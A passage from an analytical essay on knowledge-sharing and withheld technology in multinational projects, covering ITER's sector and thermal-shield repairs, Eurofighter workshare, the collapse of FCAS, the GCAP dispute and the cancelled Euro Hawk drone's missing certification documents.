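The dimensional problem was more serious than Perrier's description suggested. The factory welds four segments together to make each vessel sector, whose outer edges must later line up with those of its neighbours closely enough for automatic welding machines to join them. *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, by Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, reports large deviations in the edges of the first three sectors to arrive, all of them Korean because Europe had not yet delivered any. Nuclear Engineering International put the gaps and misalignments at up to two centimetres.

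Noh (2025), in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, the slides for the same conference, attributes the problem to the factory machining the edges on the separate segments without allowing for how much the metal would shrink when welded. The remedy for later sectors was to machine the edges last.

ITER also found cracks in the thermal shield, a layer of metal panels that keeps the vessel's heat away from the very cold magnets around it. In December 2021, acceptance tests revealed leaks in three of the pipes that carry cooling gas on the panels. The cause was later identified as stress corrosion cracking, in which cracks grow through metal that is under tension and exposed to chemicals such as chlorides. Noh and colleagues linked the chlorides to the process for coating the panels with silver.

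At first the engineers thought that the trouble might affect only the panels around some of the vessel's openings. Those panels had about 1 km of pipe, while the other components had about 23 km and no leaks. In September 2022, however, the engineers found shallow cracks in the other components too. A finished section had by then been in the pit for four months. Nobody can repair the shield once it is enclosed between the vessel and the magnets. According to ITER's slides for the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026), the corrosion would have made the assembled reactor inoperable.

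ITER publicly announced in November 2022 that both components needed extensive repairs, eleven months after it had found the first leaks.

ITER then decided to lift the finished section out of the pit and take it apart, although it expected a delay of about three years. Welders added metal where the vessel edges had too little, and portable milling machines cut the edges to shape. For the shield, the Indian company INOX-CVA removed about 11 km of pipe and a tonne of silver coating, welded on new pipe and polished the panels.

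The repairs uncovered another defect. Some panels arrived at the repair workshop with corrosion spots, partly because they had stood in humid conditions at a port after a customs inspection. Engineers found that the silver layer on them was only a few micrometres thick, although the specification called for more than five. The thin layer had left gaps in the protection.

Noh and colleagues do not give a cost for the repairs. When ITER presented a new plan in 2024, it estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion, but that also covered other changes, such as a new material for the reactor's inner wall. According to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* (a Russian-language report on the arrival of the last sector), ITER plans to start experiments in 2034 and begin using its full fusion fuel in 2039, four years later than in the 2016 schedule.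 The repairs account for only part of the delay, which affects all members, including those whose parts had no faults.

By October 2026, ITER had largely recovered. Assembly resumed in September 2024, and the sixth of the nine vessel sectors went into the pit in July 2026. ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026) reports that the shield repairs ended that month and the last edge repairs on 2 September. The ninth sector reached the site on 2 October, according to OKDiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). ITER expects to have all nine sectors in place by mid-2027 and welded together by early 2029.

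Barabaschi says trust with the regulator, ASNR, has been re-established. In April 2026, however, ASNR was still using its requirement on the start of assembly, and it told ITER to include the list of vessel requirements in its answers to that requirement.

### Secrecy or split responsibility

These defects came from manufacturing, not secrecy. A factory machined steel at the wrong stage, and a coating process left chlorides behind. Neither ASN's letter nor the engineers' account of the repairs mentions a trade secret or a document that a member refused to hand over. ITER found the leaks with an acceptance test and recorded the shape of the edges with 3D scans, neither of which needs confidential information from the manufacturer.

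Split responsibility is a better explanation, but it does not explain everything. A company that built the whole reactor could also have misjudged how much a 440-tonne steel part would shrink. Europe's sectors, including sector 3, also needed edge repairs, although Fusion for Energy reports that its suppliers had already re-machined the edges in the factory. The fault was therefore not limited to one country or shipyard.

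The division of work probably made the faults more expensive. A shipyard's job ends when it ships a sector, and the ITER Organization has to deal with any difficulty in welding that sector to another. An ordinary buyer could refuse a bad part and withhold payment, but the ITER Organization had no payment to withhold from the shipyard, and refusing the sector would have meant a dispute with a member that also sits on its Council. By the time the ITER Organization confirmed how serious the cracks were, it had built the affected parts into a section weighing more than a thousand tonnes. A coating thinner than specified also passed every inspection between the factory and the repair workshop.

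Members shared what they learned. Lachaise credited Korea's experience with the earlier sectors for helping the European suppliers with theirs. Firms often guard this kind of production knowledge, but two producers of the same part had reason to exchange it because their sectors have to join.

The hold point deserves some credit, but perhaps less than it seems to. It barred ITER from welding sectors together while the edges were wrong, but ITER had no second sector ready to weld in 2022. ASN's letter did not mention the thermal shield. ASN saw what the ITER Organization reported to it, and in January 2022 the organization did not yet know why the pipes were leaking.

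### What a refusal would cost the owner

The events of 2022 did not test clause 4.2.3, because nobody appears to have withheld information. They did show that the regulator was willing to stop the project. That willingness matters a great deal in the model of the owner's choice, in which an owner discloses its secret when *q* × *L* is less than *R*.

The treaty does little to raise *R*. If Japan refused to explain how it attaches its tiles, the other members could consult, ask for mediation and, if Japan agreed, go to arbitration, but no court could compel it. But if ASNR refused to let ITER operate without the explanation, Japan would have no reactor either, after two decades of contributions. Leaving would not help much, since a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost, and the licences it has granted remain in force.

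With the earlier figures, the owner expects to lose 5 units by opening the component, but might lose 60 if the reactor is lost. Even an owner who thought a leak ten times as likely would expect to lose 50 by opening the component and would still agree.

A member may have a reason to withhold a document when its absence would only delay the project. Suppose the delay again causes a total loss of 40 units, which the members bear in proportion to their contributions. Europe, with about 45%, would lose 18, so it would release the document. Korea, with about 9%, would lose 3.6, less than the 5 it risks by opening the component, so it has a reason to refuse and let the others bear most of the loss. The regulator's power works best when the missing information is essential to the licence, and less well when an operator can eventually make up for it with extra tests.

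Companies have different incentives. A supplier loses little if ITER starts late, because its customer is the Domestic Agency, which may have paid it years before. Its *R* is highest before it signs, when a refusal would lose it the contract. The European contract requires it to declare its secrets and accept the access rules at that stage. A company that finds the terms too risky can stay out or offer an older process, as can a state that faces strict access rules.

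## Eurofighter: divided work and withheld technology

The Eurofighter Typhoon is a twin-engined combat aircraft that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together and brought into service between 2003 and 2005. Several states supply its parts, as at ITER, but no single regulator licenses the aircraft. Each government pays for the aircraft, has its own industry make part of it, and decides whether its own pilots may fly it. State A in the submarine example could show its battery recipe to the safety authority and still keep it from its partners. In a fighter program of this kind, the safety authorities belong to the partners, so if Britain withholds the design of a British part from Germany, it also withholds it from Germany's safety engineers, who work for the defence ministry.

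### Four governments, one agency and several consortia

The four defence ministries buy the aircraft through the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency (NETMA). The Tornado is an older combat aircraft that Britain, Germany and Italy built together. NETMA is legally part of NATO but works only for the states in these programs. Each state has a senior representative on its Joint Steering Committee, where every decision must be unanimous (Matthews and Al-Saadi 2021, *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain*). NETMA also audits the companies, including suppliers further down the chain, to check that they are fulfilling their contracts.

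Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH, a company near Munich, coordinates the design and production of the aircraft. According to Eurofighter's *The Programme*, its ownership is 33% British, 33% German, 21% Italian and 13% Spanish. The shareholders are BAE Systems in Britain, Leonardo in Italy, and Airbus, which holds both the German and the Spanish shares. A second company, Eurojet Turbo GmbH, manages the EJ200 engine for Rolls-Royce, MTU Aero Engines of Germany, Avio of Italy and ITP of Spain. Another consortium, EuroDASS, makes the defensive aids subsystem, which detects hostile radars and missiles and tries to mislead them.

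Neither NETMA nor the Eurofighter company can simply give a partner orders. In the mid-1990s Britain's National Audit Office, which examines public spending, called the management "cumbersome and bureaucratic". Barrie reported the office's finding that Eurofighter could not impose its authority because the lines of accountability were blurred. Matthews and Al-Saadi found similar weaknesses 25 years later, including separate organizational silos that limited the flow of information. The partner companies nonetheless met often. In a single year they planned 585 meetings and held 796.

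### The arithmetic of workshare

Under a principle called *juste retour*, French for "fair return", each state's industry receives work in proportion to the number of aircraft the state buys. The governments first divided development work 33/33/21/13, roughly in line with the 765 aircraft they then expected to order. Orders shrank after the Cold War. By 1996, according to Eurofighter, the four states had agreed on how to share production, based on a new total of 620 aircraft. (Matthews and Al-Saadi attach these figures to 1985, but that was the year of the original development agreement.)

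A state's production share is its order divided by the total. Britain's order of 232 aircraft gave it 232/620, or 37.42%.

| State | Development share | Orders used to divide production | Production share | Orders after the cuts of 2009 | Share of those orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 33% | 232 | 37.42% | 160 | 33.8% |
| Germany | 33% | 180 | 29.03% | 143 | 30.2% |
| Italy | 21% | 121 | 19.52% | 96 | 20.3% |
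| Spain | 13% | 87 | 14.03% | 74 | 15.6% |

The governments did not recalculate the shares when they cut their orders again in 2009. Britain cut 72 aircraft from its order but kept its share of the work, while Spain's industry received less work than the country's orders justified. An internal BAE Systems report of 2020 gives rounded shares of 37.5%, 30%, 19.5% and 13%, which puts Spain a further point below its original entitlement.

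NETMA periodically adds up the value of the parts that the companies have sent across borders and corrects any imbalance with cash or additional work. By the end of a contract period, each state's share of the cost should match its share of the work and of the aircraft, so that each government has mostly paid its own companies.

The formula fixes the value of each state's work, but the states have to negotiate over what that work is. A €50 million contract to machine brackets counts the same as a €50 million contract to design a radar's software. The negotiators fight hardest over 42 "system design responsibilities", each of which puts one company in charge of a whole system such as communications. Matthews and Al-Saadi report that the partners regard these as the technological "crown jewels". BAE Systems holds 21 of them, Leonardo 10, Airbus in Germany seven and Airbus in Spain three. These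 add up to 41, and Matthews and Al-Saadi do not explain the difference. Germany has about 30% of the work by value but leads only a sixth of the systems. The count is a crude measure because the systems differ in importance, but it shows that a state can pay for much more of an aircraft than it understands.

### Why workshare works against secrecy

A government that insists on skilled work for its own firms is also asking for the knowledge needed to do it. Italy makes the left wing and Spain the right wing. The wings are nearly mirror images, so both manufacturers need much the same design data. Each of the four states has its own assembly line (at Warton, Turin, Manching and Getafe), where technicians have to know how the parts from all four countries fit together.

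Dividing the work has meant sending drawings abroad. The workshare formula assigned the electronics for the head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the pilot, to three factories outside Britain. They worked from British drawings and sent the electronics to Britain for final assembly. A British company, GEC, offered to develop the flight control system alone at a far lower price, but the partners chose a consortium so that each state would have a part in the work. Work on a single radio is similarly divided. Rohde & Schwarz in Germany leads it, Leonardo, Indra of Spain and another German company are suppliers, and Airbus in Spain is responsible for the whole communications system.

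Rigid workshare adds between 33% and 100% to costs, according to estimates that Matthews and Al-Saadi collected. The Independent reported that British auditors linked work-sharing to a 23% rise in development costs and a three-year delay. Cooperation can still save each state money. In the 1970s, a French official named Delpeche gave a rough formula in which a weapon developed by *n* states costs about √*n* times as much as a national project and takes about ∛*n* times as long. Four states would pay twice as much in total as one state working alone, or half as much each, and wait about 1.6 times as long. Some of the additional money pays for duplication that keeps any one state from holding all the production knowledge.

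Design knowledge spreads less readily. The leading companies keep as much of the system design as they can and pass on the equipment and installation work. Eurofighter set up five joint teams, for avionics, flight control, weapons integration and other fields, partly to reduce the separation of information between the partners. Matthews and Al-Saadi judge that the state hosting each team had too much influence over it. The British company Marconi could test foreign-made equipment but not repair it. When it found a fault, it had to send the item back to the manufacturer for repair and then test it again.

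### The engine

The engine is an obvious place to look for withheld technology. The blades in its high-pressure turbine spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and few companies can make blades that survive this. Rolls-Royce makes that turbine, MTU the compressors, Avio the low-pressure turbine and ITP the exhaust nozzle.

Because each firm makes a separate module, MTU can design a compressor from the dimensions, pressures and temperatures at the joint with the next module, without knowing Rolls-Royce's casting method. A firm can therefore keep its most valuable process secret without refusing a request, so there may be no dispute for an auditor or journalist to discover.

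There is little evidence that an engine partner refused to share anything. In 2020 a senior Rolls-Royce executive gave Matthews and Al-Saadi a list of the program's flaws, including the protection of intellectual property, national security protections and data storage. The list did not identify any technology that a partner had held back. The economist Keith Hartley, whom they cite, argues that pooling the partners' experience gave them a much better engine than one company would have developed alone. Both accounts can be true, because engineers can help a partner fix a vibration without explaining how they cast a blade. The contracts between the engine companies would show who may read which drawings, but companies rarely publish such contracts.

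### The self-protection system

More is documented about the self-protection system, which two of the four states abandoned. Germany left in November 1991 (1992 in some accounts) to save money. Spain followed in February 1992, leaving Britain and Italy to begin development. By 1995 Spain had decided to return, and its company Indra joined the work.

Germany's return took much longer. According to EuroDASS's *History*, both countries had returned by the mid-1990s, but reports from the time contradict this for Germany. In 1996, according to Jeziorski, the German defence ministry wanted to buy the shared system, but the purchase would have given German industry no part in the work. The German electronics company Dasa had spent tens of millions of marks on its own decoy and warning sensors and feared for its future in the field. The following year Barrie reported that Dasa was thought to be too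 late to join development, although it could still take part in production. Talks were continuing around 1999, when Flight International reported that the German alternative would not be ready before 2010, although Germany needed a system by 2005 or 2006.

In about 2000 the defence minister, Rudolf Scharping, asked parliament for an initial 380 million marks to pay for Germany's return. But the consortium still had no German member when it won its first production contract, for 103 aircraft, in June 2001. The company announcement, *BAE SYSTEMS-led consortium wins 300 million Eurofighter defensive aids contract* (2001), said only that the German company EADS was expected to join in the near future. By August 2005 EADS had a contract for components for the next 236 aircraft. Germany therefore returned between mid-2001 and 2005, a decade or more after leaving.

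Germany's partners had meanwhile gained knowledge from the development work, which the program agreements call generated information. The British towed decoy, a small device that an aircraft trails on a cable to draw missiles away, had flown at up to Mach 2. The decoy from Germany's Dasa had reached Mach 1.4, and nobody had connected it to the aircraft's defensive computer. Germany had stopped paying, so the knowledge went to the partners doing the work, without anyone having to withhold it from Germany.

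Doyle reported in Flight International that some German defence officials questioned whether workshare obligations had prevented a full transfer of knowledge between the EuroDASS companies, possibly at the expense of the system's performance. This is the most specific claim of withholding on the Eurofighter, but it is weak evidence. The officials only raised a question, named no item that had been withheld, and came from a group that preferred a German jammer to the shared one. If they were right, the reason may have been that each company was contracted to supply its own box but not to explain it to the others.

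The partners also openly keep some equipment and data separate. British aircraft carry laser warning receivers that, according to Flight International, are outside the shared system. Each air force also controls its own mission data, the files that list the radars a jammer may encounter and how it should respond to them. These files reveal what a state's intelligence services know, and an enemy who read them could change its radars. When Germany ordered the shared system for 38 new aircraft in 2021, ELT Group's *EuroDASS consortium signs contract to equip new German Typhoons* (2021) emphasized that Germany would keep control of its mission data and could update the system itself. Hensoldt, a German member of the consortium, helps make the equipment.

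The United States, which is not a partner in the Eurofighter program, governs the aircraft's NATO data link. The link is available only to air forces with which Washington is willing to share the cryptographic keys.

The F-35, an American fighter that Britain and Italy also fly, extends that arrangement to most of the aircraft. The United States withholds the source code, which engineers need to understand and change the software. In 2009 an American official said that no partner would receive it, although several had paid towards development. Partners program their own mission data in separate laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Britain and Australia share one, and Norway and Italy another. Italian programmers can set Italy's F-35s to recognize a new radar, but cannot change how the aircraft combines that signal with others. The arrangement avoids most of the Eurofighter's bargaining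 over design work, because one state does the integration and the others know from the start what they will not see. But their safety engineers have to rely on American assurances about the code. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the program over access to technology, and stayed after the United States gave assurances that Britain could operate its aircraft independently.

### Four clearances for one aircraft

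Civil aviation rules do not cover military aircraft, so the four governments approved the Eurofighter themselves. In June 2003 they signed a joint type acceptance, a formal agreement that the design was ready for delivery. Each state then cleared the aircraft for its own air force under its own military rules.

It is less clear what a national authority received about parts from the other three states. Matthews and Al-Saadi write that every piece of equipment arrives with a certificate of conformance, the manufacturer's signed statement that the item meets its specification. A Spanish engineer could learn from the certificate for the British-made forward fuselage that BAE Systems built it as specified. To judge whether the specification is safe, she would need the stress calculations, the fatigue test results and the assumptions behind both. Matthews and Al-Saadi do not establish how much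 of that evidence the partners shared. A shortage of documents can stop a certification, as it later did with Germany's Euro Hawk drone, but the Eurofighter entered service in all four countries, so each authority had enough evidence, or enough trust in its partners, to approve it for flight.

The program's structure gives the partner states a reason to cooperate. Suppose that Britain and Germany each hold design data that the other's certifier needs. A state that releases its data expects to lose 5 from leaks, and a state that lacks the other's data loses 20 from delays and flight restrictions. Each loses 5 if both release their data and 20 if neither does. If only Britain refuses, it loses nothing and Germany loses 25.

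In a single exchange, each state does better by refusing to share, whatever the other does. But the Eurofighter's partners have been exchanging data for about forty years, and every upgrade requires further exchanges, so the likely loss from being refused in return soon exceeds 5. Workshare strengthens this effect because it gives each state something the others need.

Spain leads three systems and Britain leads 21, so Spain has less to withhold in return, although it can obstruct decisions that Britain wants because NETMA's committee must agree unanimously. The calculation also assumes that Spain can tell when a partner has withheld something. A missing test report is easy to notice if the rules require one, but it is hard to detect a weakness that the manufacturer knew about and never wrote down.

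### FCAS: who pays for existing know-how

Eurofighter's members worked out their bargain over decades. France, Germany and Spain failed to agree on one for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which France and Germany launched in 2017 to replace the French Rafale and the German Eurofighters. Its estimated cost had reached €80–100 billion when they gave up on it, according to Euronews (2026). The quarrel between Dassault Aviation and Airbus over leadership reflected a disagreement about knowledge that existed before the program began.

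Dassault has built complete fighters on its own for decades. According to CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, the company saw no reason to transfer technology and wanted the program's management to recognize its central role. Dassault feared that Airbus and Germany had joined mainly to learn how to build a fighter without France. Airbus and Germany objected that they would be paying for development without controlling it or developing any technology jointly.

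Both objections follow from the difference between background and generated information. Dassault's methods for shaping and testing a fighter are background information, but a new fighter depends on them so heavily that a partner without access to them may learn little from the new work. Germany might have paid a third of the cost and received drawings that its engineers could use to build the aircraft but not to improve the design.

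The companies were far apart on workshare too. *Koniec programu FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale*, on the Polish site Portal Obronny, reports that Dassault wanted 80% of the FCAS project, while Germany expected the equal shares set out in existing agreements. The two sides also disagreed about the right to use new technology, according to the article. Under Eurofighter's formula, a state's share depends on how much it buys. Dassault instead argued for shares based on competence, which always favours a company that already has the technology.

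Know-how was not the only cause of the collapse. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the real problem was the "requirements profile" (quoted in TWZ, *Franco-German Future Fighter Effort Collapses Over Irreconcilable Differences*). France needs an aircraft that can carry its nuclear missile and land on a carrier, and Germany needs neither. France had left the Eurofighter project in 1985 after similar arguments over a carrier aircraft and leadership. But on 8 June 2026, when the two governments announced the decision to abandon the joint fighter, they blamed disagreements between the companies (Schad and De Ruiter 2026, *France and Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*). The two explanations are hard to separate, since a company that intends to work alone has little reason to compromise on requirements.

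Dassault also had little to lose by refusing, because it could expect to build France's next fighter with or without Germany. Its chief executive, Eric Trappier, has said that it could do so with Safran and Thales for "well below" €50 billion. In the model of the owner's choice, Dassault's *R* was small and its *L* was the basis of its business. French ministers bore much more of the political damage from failure, but *FCAS*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, judged that President Macron had only limited influence over the company.

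The partners had separated by the autumn of 2026. General Jérôme Bellanger, head of the French air force, told a parliamentary committee on 14 October that France would develop its next fighter, the Avion de Combat du Futur, as a national program. Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that he wants it to fly conventional missions in 2040 and carry a nuclear missile by 2050. Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale's successor* reports that a demonstrator phase is to begin in 2027 and development of the operational aircraft in 2029. France may accept partners later, but they would join an aircraft France had already defined.

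One part of the joint work, the combat cloud, may continue. Bellanger said that France must "absolutely continue" to work with Germany on this network, through which aircraft and drones exchange data. The partners can agree on message formats for such a network without showing one another how their aircraft work, so they need to reveal much less to one another than they would for a shared fighter.

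### GCAP: Italy's complaint against Britain

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a rival project of Britain, Italy and Japan, is due to produce a fighter by 2035. Its organization is simpler than Eurofighter's. A joint government body in Reading manages the program, and Edgewing, a company that BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese partner launched in June 2025, leads the industrial work. The Italian Ministry of Defence (2025) reported that Edgewing would share the government body's headquarters.

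Putting the companies in one building has not settled what each must show the others. In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, told Amante and Balmer of Reuters that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with Italy and Japan, and urged London to bring down the "barriers of selfishness". He said Italy had removed its own barriers completely and Japan almost completely. The following January he told Kington (2026) that nothing had changed, and called the British attitude "madness".

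It is difficult to judge whether Crosetto was right because, as Forces News pointed out, he did not specify which technology Britain was holding back. He also had political reasons to complain. Italy's forecast bill for designing and developing the aircraft had risen from €6 billion in 2021 to €18.6 billion, and opposition parties were attacking it, so he stood to gain by showing that he was demanding more for the money. At a meeting in London he had described equal participation in "financial, industrial and technological terms" as the basis of the project, according to the Italian Ministry of Defence's *Minister Crosetto on official visit to London*. Even so, a minister does not lightly accuse an ally in public twice within a year, and Britain has plausible reasons for caution. Some of its relevant knowledge may come from its work on the F-35, in which case it would need American consent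 to share it.

Crosetto also said that he had ordered Leonardo to share its technology first and would see whether the others followed. In the earlier example of the two certifiers, this corresponds to a state that releases its data without waiting, risking a loss of 25, in the hope that its partner will reciprocate over the following years. An Italian minister can do this only with Italian technology, so he cannot release what engineers at Leonardo's large British subsidiary know under British secrecy rules.

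The dispute did not stop the program. Kington (2026), in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*, reported that the three governments awarded a £4.6 billion development contract in July 2026. Canada became the first observer that month. In early December, UA.News reported in *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm participation in new fighter programme* that a British minister had said all three states remained committed and that each would choose its own drones to fly alongside the fighter.

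Germany's position was unresolved. In October, Airbus, which had represented Germany and Spain in FCAS, called GCAP one possibility among others, according to Boursorama's *Avion de combat*. Germany and Spain were also considering Sweden and its manufacturer, Saab. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was open to German participation, but Mediafax's *Italia se opune planurilor Germaniei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report, says Crosetto firmly opposed giving Germany an equal role. Italian and Japanese officials feared delays and the loss of contracts to German firms. Edgewing's chief executive, Marco Zoff, insisted in Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter* that the program could add companies without undue delay.

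Crosetto proposed that Germany become an observer like Canada, which would give it no part in designing or developing the aircraft. A German official called this unacceptable. Germany wanted full membership and a significant share of the work in return for its money, and its engineers could not do that work without some of the knowledge that Italy accuses Britain of withholding.

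## Euro Hawk: a drone whose certifier could not get the documents

The Euro Hawk was a large unmanned aircraft that Germany ordered in 2007 to intercept radio and radar signals. The defence ministry gave it up in May 2013, after spending more than €600 million, because the military's certifiers lacked much of the evidence they needed and obtaining it would have cost nearly as much again. The Eurofighter partners could each hold back something the others wanted, but Germany could not, because it was buying an American aircraft and had no part in designing it.

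The American company Northrop Grumman supplied the airframe, a version of the US Air Force's high-altitude Global Hawk drone. The European company EADS, now Airbus, developed the German listening equipment, called ISIS (Integrated Signal Intelligence System). According to Defense Industry Daily's *RQ-4 Euro Hawk UAV*, the two companies each owned half of Euro Hawk GmbH, the firm that signed the contract, and the drones would have replaced manned aircraft in service since 1972. German engineers had full access to ISIS but little access to the inner workings of the aircraft that carried it.

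### From contract to cancellation

German officers knew early on that the United States might not release everything. In 2001 General Harald Kujat, the head of the armed forces, noted that Washington's position on technology transfer would matter, and that Germany still had much to settle before any drone could fly in controlled airspace. Joachim Spatz, a member of parliament for the liberal FDP, quoted these warnings in a debate recorded in the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 17/252* (2013). Spatz had a reason to make the warnings sound as clear as possible, because his party was in government during the debate and the Social Democrats and Greens had been in office when Kujat wrote.

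In January 2007 the ministry signed a €430 million development contract for one test aircraft, and it planned to buy four more. Two years later, military inspectors criticized the manufacturer for not providing approved design documents, according to reports in the magazine *Der Spiegel* cited in *Chronicle* (2013), a timeline by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Deutsche Welle also reported that an inspector, under pressure from the ministry, eventually carried out the tests for a temporary flight permit.

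According to *Euro Hawk* (2013), an FDP statement by Spatz, officials decided in 2010 to postpone type certification, the approval of a design for regular production and use, and to concentrate on getting the test aircraft into the air. They had treated the test aircraft and the production aircraft as separate matters since 2004. The ministry could therefore end up with one working drone and no permission to use any others.

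The test aircraft first flew in California in June 2010. In July 2011 it flew to Manching in Bavaria in 22 hours. American authorities had refused to let it cross the United States, and its controllers reportedly lost contact with it for a time. Its temporary permit allowed takeoff and landing only in restricted airspace.

In late 2011 the ministry learned that full certification would cost an additional €500–600 million. It continued the test flights, partly to finish testing ISIS, and stopped in May 2013, when design documents were missing for some 120 components. Federal auditors put development spending at €668 million, according to DW's *Auditor slams Euro Hawk project* (2013).

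### What a certifier does with the documents

A type certificate covers a design, including aircraft not yet built to it. Before granting one, certifiers need to know what each important part is made of, what loads and temperatures it can take, how it might fail, and how the aircraft will behave if the part does fail.

To approve an actuator, the motor that moves a control surface on the wing, the certifier wants its drawings, the results of vibration and cold tests, a calculation of how many hours it will last, and an analysis of whether a second actuator can take over. If software controls the motor, she also wants evidence of how the programmers specified and checked the code. Mechanics use the same papers to know when to replace the actuator, and the certifier uses them to judge a substitute if the supplier changes the alloy or goes out of business.

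It is tempting to think that enough successful flights would make up for missing papers, but a little arithmetic shows why they don't. Suppose that an aircraft suffers fatal failures at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per flight hour. The chance of flying *T* hours without one is

*e*^(−*λT*)

If an aircraft has fatal failures at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, its chance of flying *T* hours without one is *e*^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *λ*, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires *λT* to be about 3. If the certifier will accept one loss in 100,000 hours, the test aircraft has to fly 300,000 hours without a fatal failure, which would take a single drone 34 years of continuous flight. A hundred hours without a fatal failure would show only that the aircraft probably crashes less often than once in 33 hours.

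The calculation overstates what flight testing can show, because it assumes that the test flights resemble all later ones. A metal part may crack only after 5,000 hours, and a software fault may appear only when two sensors fail together over the sea in winter. Certifiers use flight tests to check that the analysis describes the real aircraft, so they need the analysis too.

Germany could have produced the missing evidence itself by testing parts in a laboratory. Bölinger (2013), in *Botched project*, reported that this would cost hundreds of millions of euros. If the full €500–600 million were spent on the 120 components, each would cost €4–5 million, but the estimate probably included other work.

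Many reports from 2013 attributed the cancellation instead to the lack of a certified system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. An EADS employee had warned about this in 2004. Bölinger wrote that the European Aviation Safety Agency had reportedly ruled out flights over populated areas for this reason, but the agency does not certify military aircraft. In December 2012, a German delegation had also told a conference in Montreal that the lack of such a system seemed acceptable. In the Bundestag debate, the Green politician Omid Nouripour argued that type certification should have become easier if the ministry had given up on flying in general air traffic, yet the Euro Hawk did not achieve even that. The lack of collision avoidance would have restricted where the drone could fly, but the missing documents stood in the way of approving the design at all.

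### Who withheld what

The inspectors blamed the manufacturer in 2009. Bölinger reported that the ministry apparently considered the American company's data insufficient, and he noted that some technical data in arms projects is always confidential.

Spatz's account in the FDP statement is more specific. He wrote that the American partners either could not produce the documents that German certification required or were not allowed to send them because of American rules. Only the second is a secrecy problem, in which the State Department will not release a document that exists. More trust would not produce a document that nobody ever wrote. Spatz did not say how many of the gaps were of each kind.

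Many of the documents may never have existed in the form Germany wanted. The Global Hawk began in the 1990s as an American demonstration project, meant to get a working aircraft flying quickly, and the US Air Force later accepted it under its own rules. Northrop Grumman had no reason in those years to prepare a file for a German certifier. The United States also kept developing the Global Hawk while Germany was working on its own version, so papers for a newer American model would not necessarily cover the German one. Spatz considered this continued development the main reason for the rise in costs.

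In a joint statement with Northrop Grumman and EADS, EuroHawk GmbH maintained that the complete system had performed "flawlessly and safely" throughout the flight tests. DW quoted the companies as calling media reports of flight control problems and excessive certification costs inaccurate. Managers from Northrop Grumman and EADS argued before a parliamentary inquiry that summer that the money had not been wasted, according to sUAS News' *Euro Hawk surveillance drone panel hears Northrup Grumman and EADS-Cassidian* (2013).

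The companies' claim about the flights is hard to reconcile with the reports of lost radio contact in 2011, and even if entirely correct, it would not have replaced the design evidence. Their objection to the cost estimate deserves more weight. The figure of €500–600 million came from the ministry, which cancelled the project without carrying out the tests, so their actual cost is unknown. Once the ministry had decided to cancel, it had little reason to look for a cheaper way to continue, while the manufacturer hoped to sell Global Hawks elsewhere and so had a strong incentive to say that certification was affordable.

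The contract was also partly responsible, but it is hard to say how much. Germany seems to have asked for the documents. In *Weitere Verwendung der HALE-Drohne Euro Hawk* (2014), its written answers to the Left party in the Bundestag, the government agreed with its lawyers that the deadline for a claim depended on when officials could have known that the documents fell short of what the contract had led Germany to expect in extent, quality and usability. So the contract did contain some promise about documents, but it provided no effective remedy if they turned out to be useless to a German certifier.

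The Left party's questions also quoted a military blog, *Augen geradeaus*. According to the blog, the lawyers had written that the manufacturers might have made objectively false statements about certifying the drone, or knowingly concealed something. The government did not confirm this, and replied that the quoted passages concerned how far the Global Hawk's American certification papers could be used in Germany.

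The defence committee investigated the affair as a committee of inquiry, with a deadline of 31 August 2013. The Bundestag's *Untersuchungsauftrag* (2013) set out the committee's mandate, which covered what the contract required and what the government had done to examine liability claims. The committee's report, Drucksache 17/14650, did not settle who was to blame, and the parties drew opposite conclusions from the same files three weeks before an election. Markus Grübel, for the governing Christian Democrats, traced the problems to the years before the contract. The Social Democrat Rainer Arnold considered the contract sound and blamed ministers for failing to supervise it.

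The auditors' findings supported arguments on both sides. In the debate, Grübel said the auditors thought the ministry had been naive in the negotiations up to 2006, because it failed to recognize or properly assess the certification risks. Their witness, Angelika Bauch, told the inquiry that project controls had not worked. According to DW, she said the ministry should have considered cancelling the project in 2009, while Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures* reported that the ministry should have reassessed it in 2011.

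### The auditors could not read the files either

Citing confidentiality toward the American side, the defence ministry initially blacked out passages in the documents it gave to the Federal Court of Auditors, which checks government spending. In 2013, amid growing criticism, the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, announced that the auditors would receive the documents uncensored. The FDP credited the change to meetings it had demanded since February.

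The legal obstacle was a Technical Assistance Agreement, the American licence under which companies may share export-controlled technical knowledge with foreigners. The government explained to the Bundestag that anyone not listed in the agreement may not possess the documents it covers. Neither the auditors nor members of parliament were listed. They had a clear official need to read the documents, but they also needed approval from Washington.

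The ministry applied at short notice for a one-off export licence, and the State Department approved it. The ministry then classified the documents as Secret to stop them from spreading. It also classified part of its answer to the Left party and left that part in a secure room where members of the Bundestag could read it.

The United States seems to have consented fairly readily once Germany asked, so the auditors' problem was mostly that nobody had thought to put them on the list. The certifiers could not have solved their problem the same way, because the auditors wanted papers that the German ministry already had, whereas the certifiers wanted design evidence that was still in the United States or did not yet exist.

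### What the failure cost each side

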